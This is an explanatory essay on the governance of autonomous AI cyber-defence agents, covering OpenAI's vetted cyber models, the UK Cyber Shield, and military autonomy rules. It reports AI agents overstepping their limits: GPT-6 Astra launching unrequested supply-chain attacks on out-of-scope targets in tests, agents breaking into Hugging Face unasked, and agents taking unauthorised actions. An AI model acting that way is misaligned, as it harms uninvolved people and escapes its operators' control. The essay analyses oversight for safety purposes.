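An attacker who cannot pass the checks may try to steal the account of someone who has. OpenAI protects well against password theft. Individuals in Daybreak must log in with a physical key whose secret part nobody can copy, and anyone who loses every way of logging in must wait 48 hours to recover the account. For GPT-6 Cyber, the list of approved internet addresses also prevents an attacker from using a stolen project key unless they can work from inside the company's network.

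Organisations follow a separate procedure. In May, OpenAI allowed them to state that their login system resisted phishing instead of enrolling each user in OpenAI's own. This is much easier for a large company, but OpenAI then relies on the statement being true. A physical key also does not stop a dishonest employee, or an intruder who controls a computer on which an engineer has already logged in. In those cases, someone has to notice that the account is being used differently.

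Vetting can also fail because the provider makes a mistake. OpenAI has admitted that a technical error in its verification process affected some individual Blue accounts. The company removed their access and told the users to apply again. It has not said whether anyone unsuitable gained access, but legitimate defenders lost the tool while they reapplied.

### A provider that polices its customers

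OpenAI writes the rules, decides who meets them, watches for violations and hears appeals. It also earns money from the customers it watches, so suspending a large customer may cost it much more than suspending an independent researcher. OpenAI sells its own security tools too, so some of the companies that depend on its approval may be its competitors.

OpenAI's replies partly address this. It warns customers that spending money does not buy approval. When a customer has labelled an individual user's requests, OpenAI warns that user and has a person review the case before suspending them. Under Private Safety Processing, customers can check an alert against their own records instead of relying on OpenAI's account. OpenAI also says it does not train its models on business customers' data unless they agree.

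OpenAI still makes the final decision about access. Customers who believe they have lost access unfairly can ask its support staff to restore it, but the staff cannot reverse a failed identity check or explain the checks behind it. An outside body could hear appeals or check whether OpenAI treats large and small customers alike. It could compare how often OpenAI suspends each group without reading anyone's prompts.

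### Attacks that nobody requested

Besides being misused by people, a model might launch attacks on its own. In September 2026, AISI reported a simulated test of this danger, using a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack, which corrupts software that other people rely on, even though nobody had asked for it and the targets were outside the scope of the task. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

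Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* contrasts these results with OpenAI's earlier claim that Astra excelled at "respecting task boundaries". Part of the difference between the models may be due to skill, because the percentages count completed attacks and a more capable model will complete more of those it starts. The tests ran with the filters off, so the percentages are a poor guide to ordinary use. They are more relevant to Red, where OpenAI relaxes those filters but keeps some safeguards.

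Vetting barely addresses this danger. Suppose the electricity company is honest, its engineer has logged in with a physical key, and the task is to test the company's own server. OpenAI has verified all it can about the user. If the agent then tries to corrupt a program written by a volunteer in another country, because that looks like the easiest way into the server, none of those checks will stop it. The user did not want the attack and may not know about it. Relaxing the filters can make this worse, because a filter that blocks malicious code does so whether or not the user asked for the code.

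Vetting does help afterwards, because OpenAI knows whom to call and an approved security team is more likely than a random customer to understand what its agent has done. But the volunteer whose program the agent corrupted never agreed to take part.

OpenAI wrote in August that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks from misalignment as well as misuse, and it trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the scope that researchers set. ETV Bharat reports that in OpenAI's own tests, the model avoided exploiting services outside that scope in 99.93% of cases, compared with 94.49% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. With the instructions that OpenAI adds when customers use the model, GPT-6 Cyber's figure was 100%.

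This means about one violation in 1,400 cases instead of one in 18. But the training included a simulation of the Hugging Face breach, so the model may behave better in situations that resemble its training than in new ones. AISI tested a different model in a different way, so its figures cannot confirm the improvement.

To prevent the remaining violations, someone has to limit what the agent can reach or review its actions before they take effect. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company now monitors its frontier models in most external settings, which should help it notice a violation. But OpenAI relies heavily on the operator to prevent one. In an August announcement, it made physical keys compulsory for individuals but only "strongly" encouraged Daybreak customers who use Codex, its coding agent, to turn on automatic review of risky actions. A team could therefore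 meet every requirement for proving its identity and still let its agent act without review.

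## The UK Cyber Shield: defensive agents that act on live networks

OpenAI mostly lets its Daybreak customers decide how much their agents may do without review. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, has to make the same decision for a whole country. Its planned Cyber Shield would put AI agents on the networks of government departments and of companies that supply essentials such as water and electricity. The agents would look for weaknesses, stop intruders and eventually repair flaws without waiting for a person.

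Some of these agents would have to be good at breaking into systems, so only their purpose and their users would make them defensive. Cyber Shield mainly tests the racing argument's fourth premise, that a defence will protect people once it exists. An agent that could stop an attack protects nobody if its owner is afraid to switch it on, and it can do harm if the owner switches it on too soon.

### What the NCSC plans

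GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, announced the programme in May 2026. She wanted it to work within five years and to cover energy, water, healthcare, transport and finance, according to Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*. The NCSC published an outline on 7 July.

The plan combines two kinds of agent, named after the teams in security exercises. Red agents look for ways into a system, and blue agents defend it. For example, a red agent might find a flaw in a water company's remote-access server and show that an attacker could use it. A blue agent would then install a patch, or block outside access until one was ready. If an intruder had already got in, the blue agent would cut the affected machine off from the network and send a description of the intrusion to other organisations' agents, so that they could look for the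 same signs.

SecurityWeek's *UK Government Rolls Out Agentic AI Defense Plan Alongside Industry Pledge* (2026) lists the six functions that the NCSC considers necessary, and Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* (2026) describes them in more detail:

1. **Reliable and explainable AI**, which owners can trust to make significant changes to live systems.
2. **Federated agents**, which work for separate organisations but can cooperate securely.
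3. **Vulnerability discovery and mitigation** on a scale that people could not manage.
4. **Coordinated detection and response**, in which agents learn about threats from one another.
5. **National-level scanning** of important internet addresses, to see how exposed the country is.
6. **National-level mitigation**, such as blocking a known malicious domain everywhere at once.

According to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*, the organisations that own the networks would control the agents. But Computer Weekly reports that, under the sixth function, agents might also run national operations on behalf of the UK, and that government bodies or regulators, as well as owners, might set their limits. If the NCSC wanted to block a domain that a hospital's equipment relied on, the hospital would need to know beforehand whether it could refuse.

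### What exists so far

The Record reports that automated scanning of British networks already exists in some form, but fully autonomous repair does not. The NCSC's Early Warning service tells organisations about signs of trouble on their networks. It matched and sent out over 50 million events in a year, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. In a pilot called Project DROMOS, frontier AI found hundreds of potential flaws in government code.

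In October the government said that two pilots had helped to find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities in its systems, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). It is extending the programme. The announcement does not separate serious flaws from trivial ones. The pilots also helped staff to fix flaws, which is not the same as an agent repairing a live network by itself.

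The NCSC plans to start by finding vulnerabilities and threats and move towards automated repair later, according to Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input*. By November, Cyber Shield had become a five-year programme in which the NCSC supplies the core platform and data, and companies build the defensive tools. The technology trade association techUK was still asking how its members could take part.

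The NCSC calls the planned capability "sovereign", but it expects to work with frontier AI companies, and the leading ones are American. In June 2026 a US order cut foreign nationals off from two of Anthropic's models. A similar order could cut British agents off from the models they run on, unless the agents' owners had a substitute ready on their own machines.

### Why rare attacks produce so many false alarms

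Suppose a large network produces a million events a day, such as logins and file transfers, and ten of them are malicious. A blue agent recognises 99% of malicious events, wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones, and acts on everything it flags. Each day it stops about ten malicious events and interferes with about 1,000 harmless ones. Although the agent classifies 99.9% of events correctly, only about one in a hundred of its interventions is justified.

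Catching more attacks would hardly change this ratio, since there are only ten to catch. The false-alarm rate matters much more. At 0.01%, the agent would make about 100 wrongful interventions a day, and at 0.001% it would make about ten, or about one for each correct intervention.

An organisation can still benefit from an agent that is usually wrong if its mistakes do little harm. When an agent makes 1,000 wrongful interventions for every ten correct ones, using it is worthwhile if stopping a malicious event prevents more than 100 times as much harm as a wrongful intervention causes. Locking an account for ten minutes might meet that condition, but shutting down a hospital's drug-dispensing system on the same evidence would not. Even with account locks, 1,000 wrongful ones a day would interrupt about 167 hours of work.

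If people had to check every alarm before the system acted, one day's alarms would take about 84 hours at five minutes each. A second automated check would help more: if it dismissed 95% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the real ones, about 50 wrongful interventions and nine correct ones would remain. But the second check would have to make different mistakes from the first, which is usually hard to achieve when AI systems monitor other AI systems.

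Attackers can also exploit a defender that acts by itself. Someone who learned what triggers the blue agent could make a hospital's healthy servers look infected so that the agent disconnects them.

The numbers are invented, and they cover many small mistakes on one network. They leave out the risk that a national system could make the same mistake on thousands of networks at once.

### The CrowdStrike outage

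On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to Falcon, a program that detects and blocks intruders. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can watch and stop other programs. When that part failed, Windows crashed too. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, fewer than 1% of those running Windows. Airlines cancelled flights, hospitals postponed treatment, and many family doctors in England could not open patient records.

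CrowdStrike's analysis traced the crash to an update that required 21 inputs when the program supplied only 20. The program then tried to read memory it wasn't allowed to read. An automated check should have rejected the update, but the check was faulty. CrowdStrike also sent this type of update to all its customers at once instead of trying it on a small group first.

The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Machines that had already crashed often could not start properly to receive the correction, so technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Withdrawing a change therefore does not undo its effects when the rollback needs a working computer and the change has stopped the computer from working.

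The CrowdStrike outage shows how much damage trusted defensive software can do by accident. It isn't evidence of how well AI judges threats, because no attacker was involved and no AI agent made a decision. Cyber Shield's agents would need similar authority over the machines they protect, and they would choose many more of their own actions. An agent that stops to test each change on a few machines would avoid CrowdStrike's mistake, but it would lose some of the speed that is the reason for using it.

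### Can AI repair software without breaking it?

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested automated repair in its AI Cyber Challenge. In the 2025 final, systems from seven teams had to find and patch flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used open-source programs, without human help. Across 70 challenges, the systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted, and supplied patches for 11. Each task cost about $152 on average.

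This is good evidence that AI can write patches cheaply, but the totals combine seven systems, and any one of them would have found and repaired fewer flaws. The systems also worked on copies of the code, so a failed patch reduced a team's score without interrupting a real service such as the electricity supply.

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues came closer to the conditions on a live network in *Evaluating Agentic Cybersecurity in Attack/Defense CTFs* (2025). They set AI agents against one another in 23 capture-the-flag contests, games in which hackers practise. Each contest had two teams, which both used agents to attack the other side and to defend their own machine, giving 46 attempts at attack and 46 at defence in total.

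| What counted as success | Success rate | Attempts out of 46 |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers got into the other team's machine | 28.3% | 13 |
| Defenders patched a flaw | 54.3% | 25 |
| Defenders patched a flaw and kept the service available | 23.9% | 11 |
| Defenders also prevented every intrusion | 15.2% | 7 |

Defenders succeeded almost twice as often as attackers when they did not have to keep the service running. When they had to, their success rate fell by more than half, and the difference between attack and defence was no longer statistically significant. The two sides may still differ, since 46 attempts are too few to detect a modest difference. Real defenders have the duties in the last two rows every day, whereas an attacker who fails can try again the next day.

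Both tests are more than a year old, and their models predate Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra. Newer models would almost certainly find and patch more flaws, but they would not necessarily be more careful to avoid disrupting the service they are repairing. Newer claims tend to leave this out. Lydia Zhang of Ridge Security says in Global Security Mag's *"AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders", UK official warns* that her company paired a testing tool with a coding agent and reduced an organisation's critical vulnerabilities from ten to none in four runs, but she does not mention whether everything still worked afterwards.

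### Why defenders cannot copy attackers

In September, Dave Chismon, the NCSC official who expects automated defence to struggle to keep up with AI-enabled attacks, explained why in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026). He began with a maxim he credits to the security researcher Halvar Flake, that attackers face only technical problems while defenders face only political ones.

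Part of his explanation is that attackers get clearer feedback. An attacker's program either gets in or it doesn't, so an agent can keep trying until it succeeds, but defenders often have no such signal. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, summarises the rest of the argument. A failed attack usually does the attacker little harm, but a bad patch can disconnect everyone who works remotely, and a bad firewall rule can stop a business from taking orders. Someone therefore has to weigh each defensive action and answer for the result. Chismon adds that a botched defence which takes down a company's systems may look to its board much like an attack.

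Chismon makes an exception for work that doesn't change a live system. Defenders can safely let AI attack a program before its release, or give developers the flaws it finds. Tests before release also provide the clear signal that defence usually lacks, which helps explain why the systems in DARPA's challenge did so well.

For live systems, he suggests judging each action by its reach, its impact, how critical the affected system is, how predictable the result is and whether someone can reverse it. Organisations should begin with uses such as summarising threat reports for human analysts. The harder problem is proving that an action that looks low-risk really is. In two of his examples, reported by ITPro, AI might analyse traffic records to show that an organisation knows every route by which its clients connect, or examine a program to establish every network connection it could make. With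 that proof, a blue agent could close all the other routes without the risk of closing one that the payroll system uses once a month.

Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, also quoted by Global Security Mag, thinks Chismon makes attack look too easy. Criminals have to keep their agents quiet and away from the wrong targets because a careless agent could get them arrested, while an engineer whose agent breaks a firewall has to explain the mistake at work or perhaps face a lawsuit. Krell's point probably applies less to hostile states, whose hackers rarely risk arrest.

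Krell, Zhang and Chismon agree that the main obstacle to automated defence is organisational. If they are right, building a more capable model faster does little to remove it. Supporters of racing can reply that boards are cautious because today's agents make mistakes, and that a better model would earn more trust. They are partly right, and a capable enough model might answer Chismon's research questions itself. But a company that does not know which systems it owns cannot tell a blue agent what to protect, however capable the agent is.

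### The case for acting at machine speed

Waiting for people to act is also dangerous. The NCSC says AI already lets attackers carry out reconnaissance and find flaws in minutes instead of weeks. Rik Ferguson of Forescout, who warned about harmful defensive actions in hospitals and factories, told Professional Security that he also expects human-speed defence to struggle against such attackers.

On 7 July the NCSC said that it had not yet seen an attack on real systems that was autonomous from beginning to end. Four days later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone asking them to, and the alert never reached the staff on call. A defensive agent with permission to isolate one suspicious machine might have contained the intrusion early.

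That agent would have needed very little authority. It could have disconnected the machine and then asked a person within the hour whether to keep it disconnected. The argument for machine speed is most convincing for this kind of containment, where a delay does much more harm than a mistake. Permanent repairs are usually less urgent, and mistakes in them last longer.

The evidence for an immediate emergency is mixed. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier AI might transform cyber operations within months. Software makers then issued patches at record rates, but Martin reports that by late September nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Even the AI models that reached real systems during tests that summer mostly used basic methods, such as reusing exposed passwords.

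Michael Jepson of the security company CybaVerse doubts that Cyber Shield addresses the most common problems. He told Computer Weekly that his testers often find weak passwords, poorly enforced login checks and little monitoring, and that an AI agent would not flag many of these failures. Michael Adjei of Illumio says that most organisations essential to the country still depend on legacy systems and slow patching schedules, so their defences won't really work at machine speed. The Government Cyber Action Plan of January 2026 classed about 28% of the government's technology as legacy, according to techUK.

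Kevin Marriott of Immersive asks what would happen to the flaws that a national scanner found. Many might go unrepaired, since Project Glasswing found far more flaws than maintainers could repair. Blue agents might clear such a backlog, which is the best reason to develop automated repair despite its risks. But according to techUK, the NCSC's annual review warns that automated repair cannot fix insecure foundations. The NCSC prefers technology that prevents whole classes of flaw.

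### Deciding what an agent may do alone

The NCSC helped write *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance that the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its allied counterparts published in 2026. The guidance tells organisations to start small and use agents only for low-risk tasks, according to the summary in New Business. It also asks them to consider whether something simpler would do, such as dropping a repetitive task that has little value. Cyber Shield aims to make significant changes to critical networks in real time, which is a very high-risk task for an agent.

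An organisation can follow the guidance and still work towards that aim by extending an agent's authority one type of action at a time. Krell proposes approving classes of low-risk, reversible actions in advance, and keeping human approval for changes with broad or uncertain effects. The table applies this idea to an imaginary water company.

| Action | Result of a mistake | Supervision |
|---|---|---|
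| Summarise threat reports | An analyst gets a misleading summary | An analyst decides whether to act on it |
| Disconnect one office laptop for 30 minutes | One employee loses half an hour | Approved in advance, and ends automatically |
| Patch the billing website | Customers cannot pay | The agent tests the patch on a copy, and a person approves its release |
| Change the firewall that protects the pumps | Engineers may lose control of the pumps | A named engineer approves each change |
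| Block an internet address for every water company | Many companies lose a service at once | People at the NCSC and the companies approve it, then introduce it in stages |

The same action can belong in different rows depending on the machine. Disconnecting a laptop is harmless in the billing office but not in the control room. The agent therefore needs an accurate list of what each machine does, and many organisations don't have one.

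Before giving an agent permission to act, the company could run it in "shadow mode", in which it records what it would have done but changes nothing. Staff then check the proposals. If the agent makes 3,000 proposals of one type without a mistake, and they are typical of future cases, the company can be about 95% confident that the error rate for that type is below one in 1,000. An agent might propose 3,000 laptop disconnections in a few months, but it may never propose that many changes to the pumps' firewall, so the company can't show in the same way that those changes are safe. Actions with the worst consequences often have the least evidence of safety, which is a good reason to keep a person in charge of them.

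### Undoing mistakes and stopping the agent

A rollback should work even if the agent, its network connection or the affected machine has failed. One method is to make each change expire unless a person confirms it, which some network equipment already does. The company also has to practise the rollback, because an untested backup may be empty. Some actions cannot be rolled back, such as deleting the only copy of a log.

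A cap on the number of interventions helps when the agent's judgement fails completely. In the earlier calculation, the agent made about 1,000 wrongful interventions a day, or 42 an hour. If the company capped interventions at 20 an hour, the agent would reach the cap within half an hour and have to call someone. An attacker might set off false alarms to use up the cap, so the person who answers must be able to raise it.

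In August 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents took unauthorised actions, the NCSC published interim advice. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the advice told organisations not to rely only on a model's own safeguards, but also to give each agent its own identity and short-lived credentials, block network connections by default and log what the agent does. Separate identities matter in a system with both red and blue agents because, if the two share an account, investigators cannot tell whether a strange login was a test, a repair or an intruder using stolen credentials.

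The NCSC also wants organisations to make their agents' traffic easy for others to recognise, according to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*. If a red agent strayed onto another organisation's network, that organisation could then at least trace it. Hugging Face had no such help in identifying OpenAI's agents.

Someone must be able to stop an agent at once. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the NCSC's earlier guidance tells organisations to establish before deployment who owns the agent, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. Stopping it may mean cutting off both its network access and its connection to the model. Harshil Parikh of Checkmarx, which builds agents, compares deploying one to taking on "a user who works nights and weekends and never asks permission", so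 the person with authority to stop it has to be reachable at those times too.

Stopping a blue agent during an attack also removes part of the defence. The water company needs ordinary protections that keep working without the agent, such as separate networks for the office and the pumps. Chismon likewise tells organisations to keep improving their security by traditional means while they wait for agents they can rely on.

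### Who would watch a national system?

The owner of each network would have the best view of what the agents did there, and the most to lose from a mistake. But a small water company may have nobody who can read an agent's records. The NCSC, or the company that supplied the model, might notice that agents in several organisations were making the same mistake.

The NCSC would be a somewhat awkward overseer, because it would be judging a system built on its own platform. Its parent agency, GCHQ, also has an interest in software flaws, because it breaks into foreign computers to gather intelligence and has acknowledged that it sometimes keeps a flaw secret for that purpose. Red agents working across the country would find many flaws, and companies may hesitate to share them with the NCSC unless they know what GCHQ will do with them. Pete Luban of the security company AttackIQ expects trusted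 sharing between government and industry to be one of the programme's biggest challenges.

Responsibility for mistakes also becomes less clear when many organisations share a defence. Donald McFarlane of Xcape argues in Global Security Mag that liability should follow control, and that several parties may share it. An operator that gives an agent too much authority and too little supervision would be liable for doing so. If the NCSC told every water company's agents to block an address, and the block stopped one company's pumps, that company could fairly say it had not made the decision. The NCSC could answer that the company knew its own pumps and had allowed its agent to obey. To settle the dispute, an outside investigator would need records from both, including the reasons for the national instruction, which an intelligence agency might prefer to keep secret.

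## Patriot missiles and the exemption for defensive weapons

The NCSC still has to decide what Cyber Shield's agents may do on their own. Armed forces faced this problem decades ago in missile defence, where an attack can arrive within a minute. The American Patriot system finds incoming missiles and aircraft by radar and fires interceptors at them. Its crew can decide when to fire or leave the system to fire automatically.

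During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March one battery hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 2 April another hit an American F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Patriot followed programmed rules and did not use modern AI, but its operators faced the same difficulty as anyone who supervises a fast automated defence.

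Patriot is meant for defence and its design largely limits it to that, since its interceptors are little use for attacking a city. The shootings bear on the racing argument's fourth premise, that a defence will protect people once it exists. American policy also exempts some defensive weapons like Patriot from a review that other autonomous weapons must undergo. The policy is a rare official ruling on whether defensive systems need less oversight.

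### Why the batteries fired

According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of its inquiry, Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters. The jet met the software's criteria for such a missile as it descended towards its base. Those criteria covered many anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have had.

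The crew sent the aircraft an electronic request to identify itself and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's identification equipment had lost power. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had limited information about what else was flying. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The inquiry found that they had followed the rules for self-defence, but that their training had focused on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet when it changed course.

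The Patriot system mistook the F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, describes the incident in *Army of None* (2018). An officer responding to the false alarm ordered a battery to make its launchers ready. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready, although nobody had ordered it to.

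In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on Patriot's performance in Iraq. Patriot had done its main job well, engaging nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and probably stopping all of them. It worked largely automatically, and the army had trained operators to trust its software, which suits a heavy missile attack. But in Iraq there were about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, and the task force estimated that batteries had observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With two million observations, an error rate of one in a million is enough to shoot down two aircraft. A blue agent defending a network has the same problem when attacks are rare. The task force wanted operators to have more control, which meant changing the software, the displays and the training.

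### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The directive requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", a phrase that did not appear anywhere in Pentagon policy, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*.

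Most autonomous weapons must pass a senior review twice, on top of the checks that War on the Rocks notes all weapons go through. Three officials must approve the weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces field it. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to non-targets, that tests were realistic and that someone will watch for changes that could cause failures. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need.

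An autonomous weapon can skip the senior review if it meets all of these conditions:

- Operators supervise it and can stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage.
- It selects and engages materiel, meaning military equipment, and not people.
- It provides local defence against an attack that leaves little time or comes in overwhelming numbers.
- It protects an installation, ship, vehicle or aircraft with people in it.

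The conditions for the exemption are narrower than "more defensive in nature", which is how DefenseScoop (2023) described the exempt systems. A weapon that defends a base by firing at soldiers still needs the full review.

The 2023 text added an exemption that is harder to justify. It covers supervised weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles against materiel, and it does not mention time-critical or overwhelming attacks. It can therefore apply even when no lives are at risk and the operator has plenty of time. The analyst Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that the exemption made it easier to develop an armed robot dog.

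Most other requirements still apply to exempt weapons. Developers must test them realistically, including against an enemy trying to fool them, and must test later changes. Lawyers must review them, and operators need training, clear feedback and a clear way to switch functions off. The service that owns a weapon must monitor whether changes in its design or surroundings require new tests. Officials must record why the weapon qualifies for the exemption, and commanders need approval for uses the exemption doesn't cover.

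Directive 3000.09 does not cover cyber capabilities, whether offensive or defensive. A ship's defensive gun that is exempt from the senior review still needs an operator who can stop it, but the directive does not require one for a defensive AI agent on the Pentagon's network. Other laws and policies still apply to that agent.

This wording dates from 25 January 2023 and may since have changed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. President Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, so the deadline was 3 September. It is unclear whether the department met it.

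### Do the reasons for the exemption hold up?

The conditions suggest three reasons for the exemption: incoming attacks leave little time, the targets are objects, and an operator can intervene.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little time to decide, and a real anti-radiation missile might have killed them if they had waited. Such urgency is a good reason to let a machine act quickly, but a poor reason to skip a review before deployment, when nobody has to decide within a minute. Reviewers might have questioned the broad criteria that led the system to classify a descending jet as a missile, though they might also have missed the combination of faults that killed the Tornado's crew.

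Supporters of the exemption can reply that reviews delay protection, and that soldiers without a missile defence may die in the meantime. But the waiver for urgent need already covers the worst cases. Human Rights Watch (2023) also notes that a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the senior review, so there is little evidence of how long it takes.

Restricting a weapon to objects protects people only if nobody is inside those objects. Both aircraft were materiel, and three people died in them. The Department of Defense's 2012 version of the directive instead allowed supervised weapons to defend crewed sites as long as they did not select "humans as targets". A missile crew that mistakes a jet for a missile and fires at it complies with either wording, so the condition protects infantry more than pilots.

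The Patriot cases cast the most doubt on the idea that an operator can intervene. In the Tornado case, a crew decided to fire, which is more human control than the exemption demands. The operators could have held fire, but almost everything they knew came from the software that had made the mistake. In the F/A-18 case, the officer who readied the launchers did not intend to fire, so there was no decision that anyone could have reconsidered. An off switch helps only if the operator has independent information, enough time and an accurate idea of what the system will do next. Partly for this reason, the directive calls for clear displays and training, but no senior official from outside the programme checks whether those for exempt weapons are good enough.

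### Who checks the weapons now?

The armed forces develop, operate and oversee these weapons, and recent policy preserves this arrangement. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the June memorandum places accountability for AI in the military chain of command rather than with external regulators. The memorandum also directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade a system on which American forces depend. This is sensible for a soldier under fire, but it prevents a provider from stopping a model it has found to be faulty.

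The Pentagon has sped up approval specifically for defensive weapons. On 28 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo about systems that shoot down or disable drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, legal reviews should take no more than ten days once reviewers have the information they need, and commanders must weigh the risk of delay as well as the risk of using the weapon. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation. The memo doesn't change the rules on using these weapons, and delay can lead to deaths, but officials with doubts now have one more reason to approve a request.

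Human supervision of actions that AI initiates may also spread from last-minute defence to other uses of force. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, covers a targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April. The doctrine describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring"; at present, a person initiates them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

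The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, asked ten officials about ten military AI projects, not all of them weapons. Three of the officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that helps teach staff the Pentagon's guidelines had filled three of its ten posts.

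A Senate committee wants to write some of the directive into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft from June that would require a way to stop a weapon, records of how it selected its targets, and a central collection of failures and near misses. Records of near misses would be especially useful, since in 2003 they might have revealed that Patriot was mistaking aircraft for missiles before it killed anyone. The draft also urges the Pentagon to use these technologies as much as it can.

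### The exceptions in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act mentions defence in two unrelated exceptions. It classes AI safety components of critical infrastructure as high-risk, for example a program that monitors water pressure. Recital 55, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, adds that components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes" do not count. A water company's intrusion detector therefore avoids the high-risk duties that would follow from being a safety component, such as human oversight and logging. (Those duties do not apply yet in any case.)

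The recital applies according to a component's purpose, regardless of what happens when the component fails. It could cover an agent that guards the firewall in front of a water company's pumps, even though a bad firewall rule might cut engineers off from the pumps.

Article 2 of the Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whoever operates it. "Defence" here means the armed forces' work in general, so the exclusion covers an attack drone as well as a missile shield. If someone also uses the system for a civilian purpose, such as policing, the Act applies.

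| Rule | What it exempts | What still applies |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, supervised defensive weapons | The two senior reviews | Testing, legal review, training, monitoring and an operator who can stop the weapon |
| Directive 3000.09, cyber capabilities | The whole directive, for attack and defence | The law of war and other Pentagon policies |
| AI Act, cybersecurity components | High-risk status as a safety component of infrastructure | The Act's other rules, and EU law on network security |
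| AI Act, military systems | The whole Act, for attack and defence | International law and national law |

The American exemption for supervised weapons is the only one of the four that sets conditions on how people control the system.

### Scoring control instead of purpose

Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, propose judging a state's cyber system by how much control people have over it. They take a weighted average of five factors, each scored from 0 to 1: understanding of the system (25%), ability to predict its targets (25%), ability to override it (30%), time available to intervene (10%) and quality of the records afterwards (10%).

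To pass, a system must score at least 0.7*p* + 0.28, where *p* is the probability that the target most likely to be civilian really is civilian. The 0.28 comes from the override score of a barely acceptable system, which the paper derives by requiring the military advantage to be 15 times the harm. Both the ratio and the weights are illustrative, and no court has adopted the ratio.

Nayak and colleagues wanted to include a real defensive system that acts on its own. Every government system they could find only detected threats and alerted an analyst, so they invented an autonomous one. It has passed a legal review, has a kill switch and logs its actions for legislators to examine. It is not allowed to disrupt or destroy anything outside its own state's networks. They gave this system a score of 0.91.

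If *p* is 85%, the pass mark is 0.875 and the system passes, but if the target is certainly civilian, such as a hospital or a water supply, the pass mark is 0.98 and it fails. The system is equally defensive in both cases. A rule that exempted it for being defensive would ignore how likely the target is to be civilian, which determines whether the system passes.

Even the pass is uncertain, because when Nayak and colleagues had three independent raters score the same system, all three put it between 0.80 and 0.82, below the pass mark of 0.875. The raters were separate runs of a language model, so their scores are only weak evidence that the original was too generous. They are better evidence that a developer who writes its own assessment can easily arrive at a passing score. The paper's negative finding is better supported. Eleven real cyber operations that governments or security companies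 have attributed to states scored between 0.19 and 0.66, and the raters scored them even lower.

Averages can also hide a serious weakness. A system with 0.6 for override and perfect scores everywhere else gets 0.88 overall, above the pass mark of 0.875, although its operators might be unable to stop it when they need to. Nayak and colleagues therefore want every score checked separately. They acknowledge that many defensive systems lack a real-time override by design, because speed is their main advantage. A system with no override could get at most 0.70 overall, and they do not settle whether such systems deserve a different pass mark.

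Their scale would also rate Patriot favourably on override, since the crew that fired on the Tornado was free not to fire. The scale doesn't measure whether an operator who can stop the system would know that it was wrong.

### Where missiles and software differ

If a rule for cyber defence copied the Pentagon's exemption, the "materiel" condition would exclude almost no software, though it excludes some missile systems. This is because nearly everything a software agent acts on is equipment, including a hospital's drug-dispensing system.

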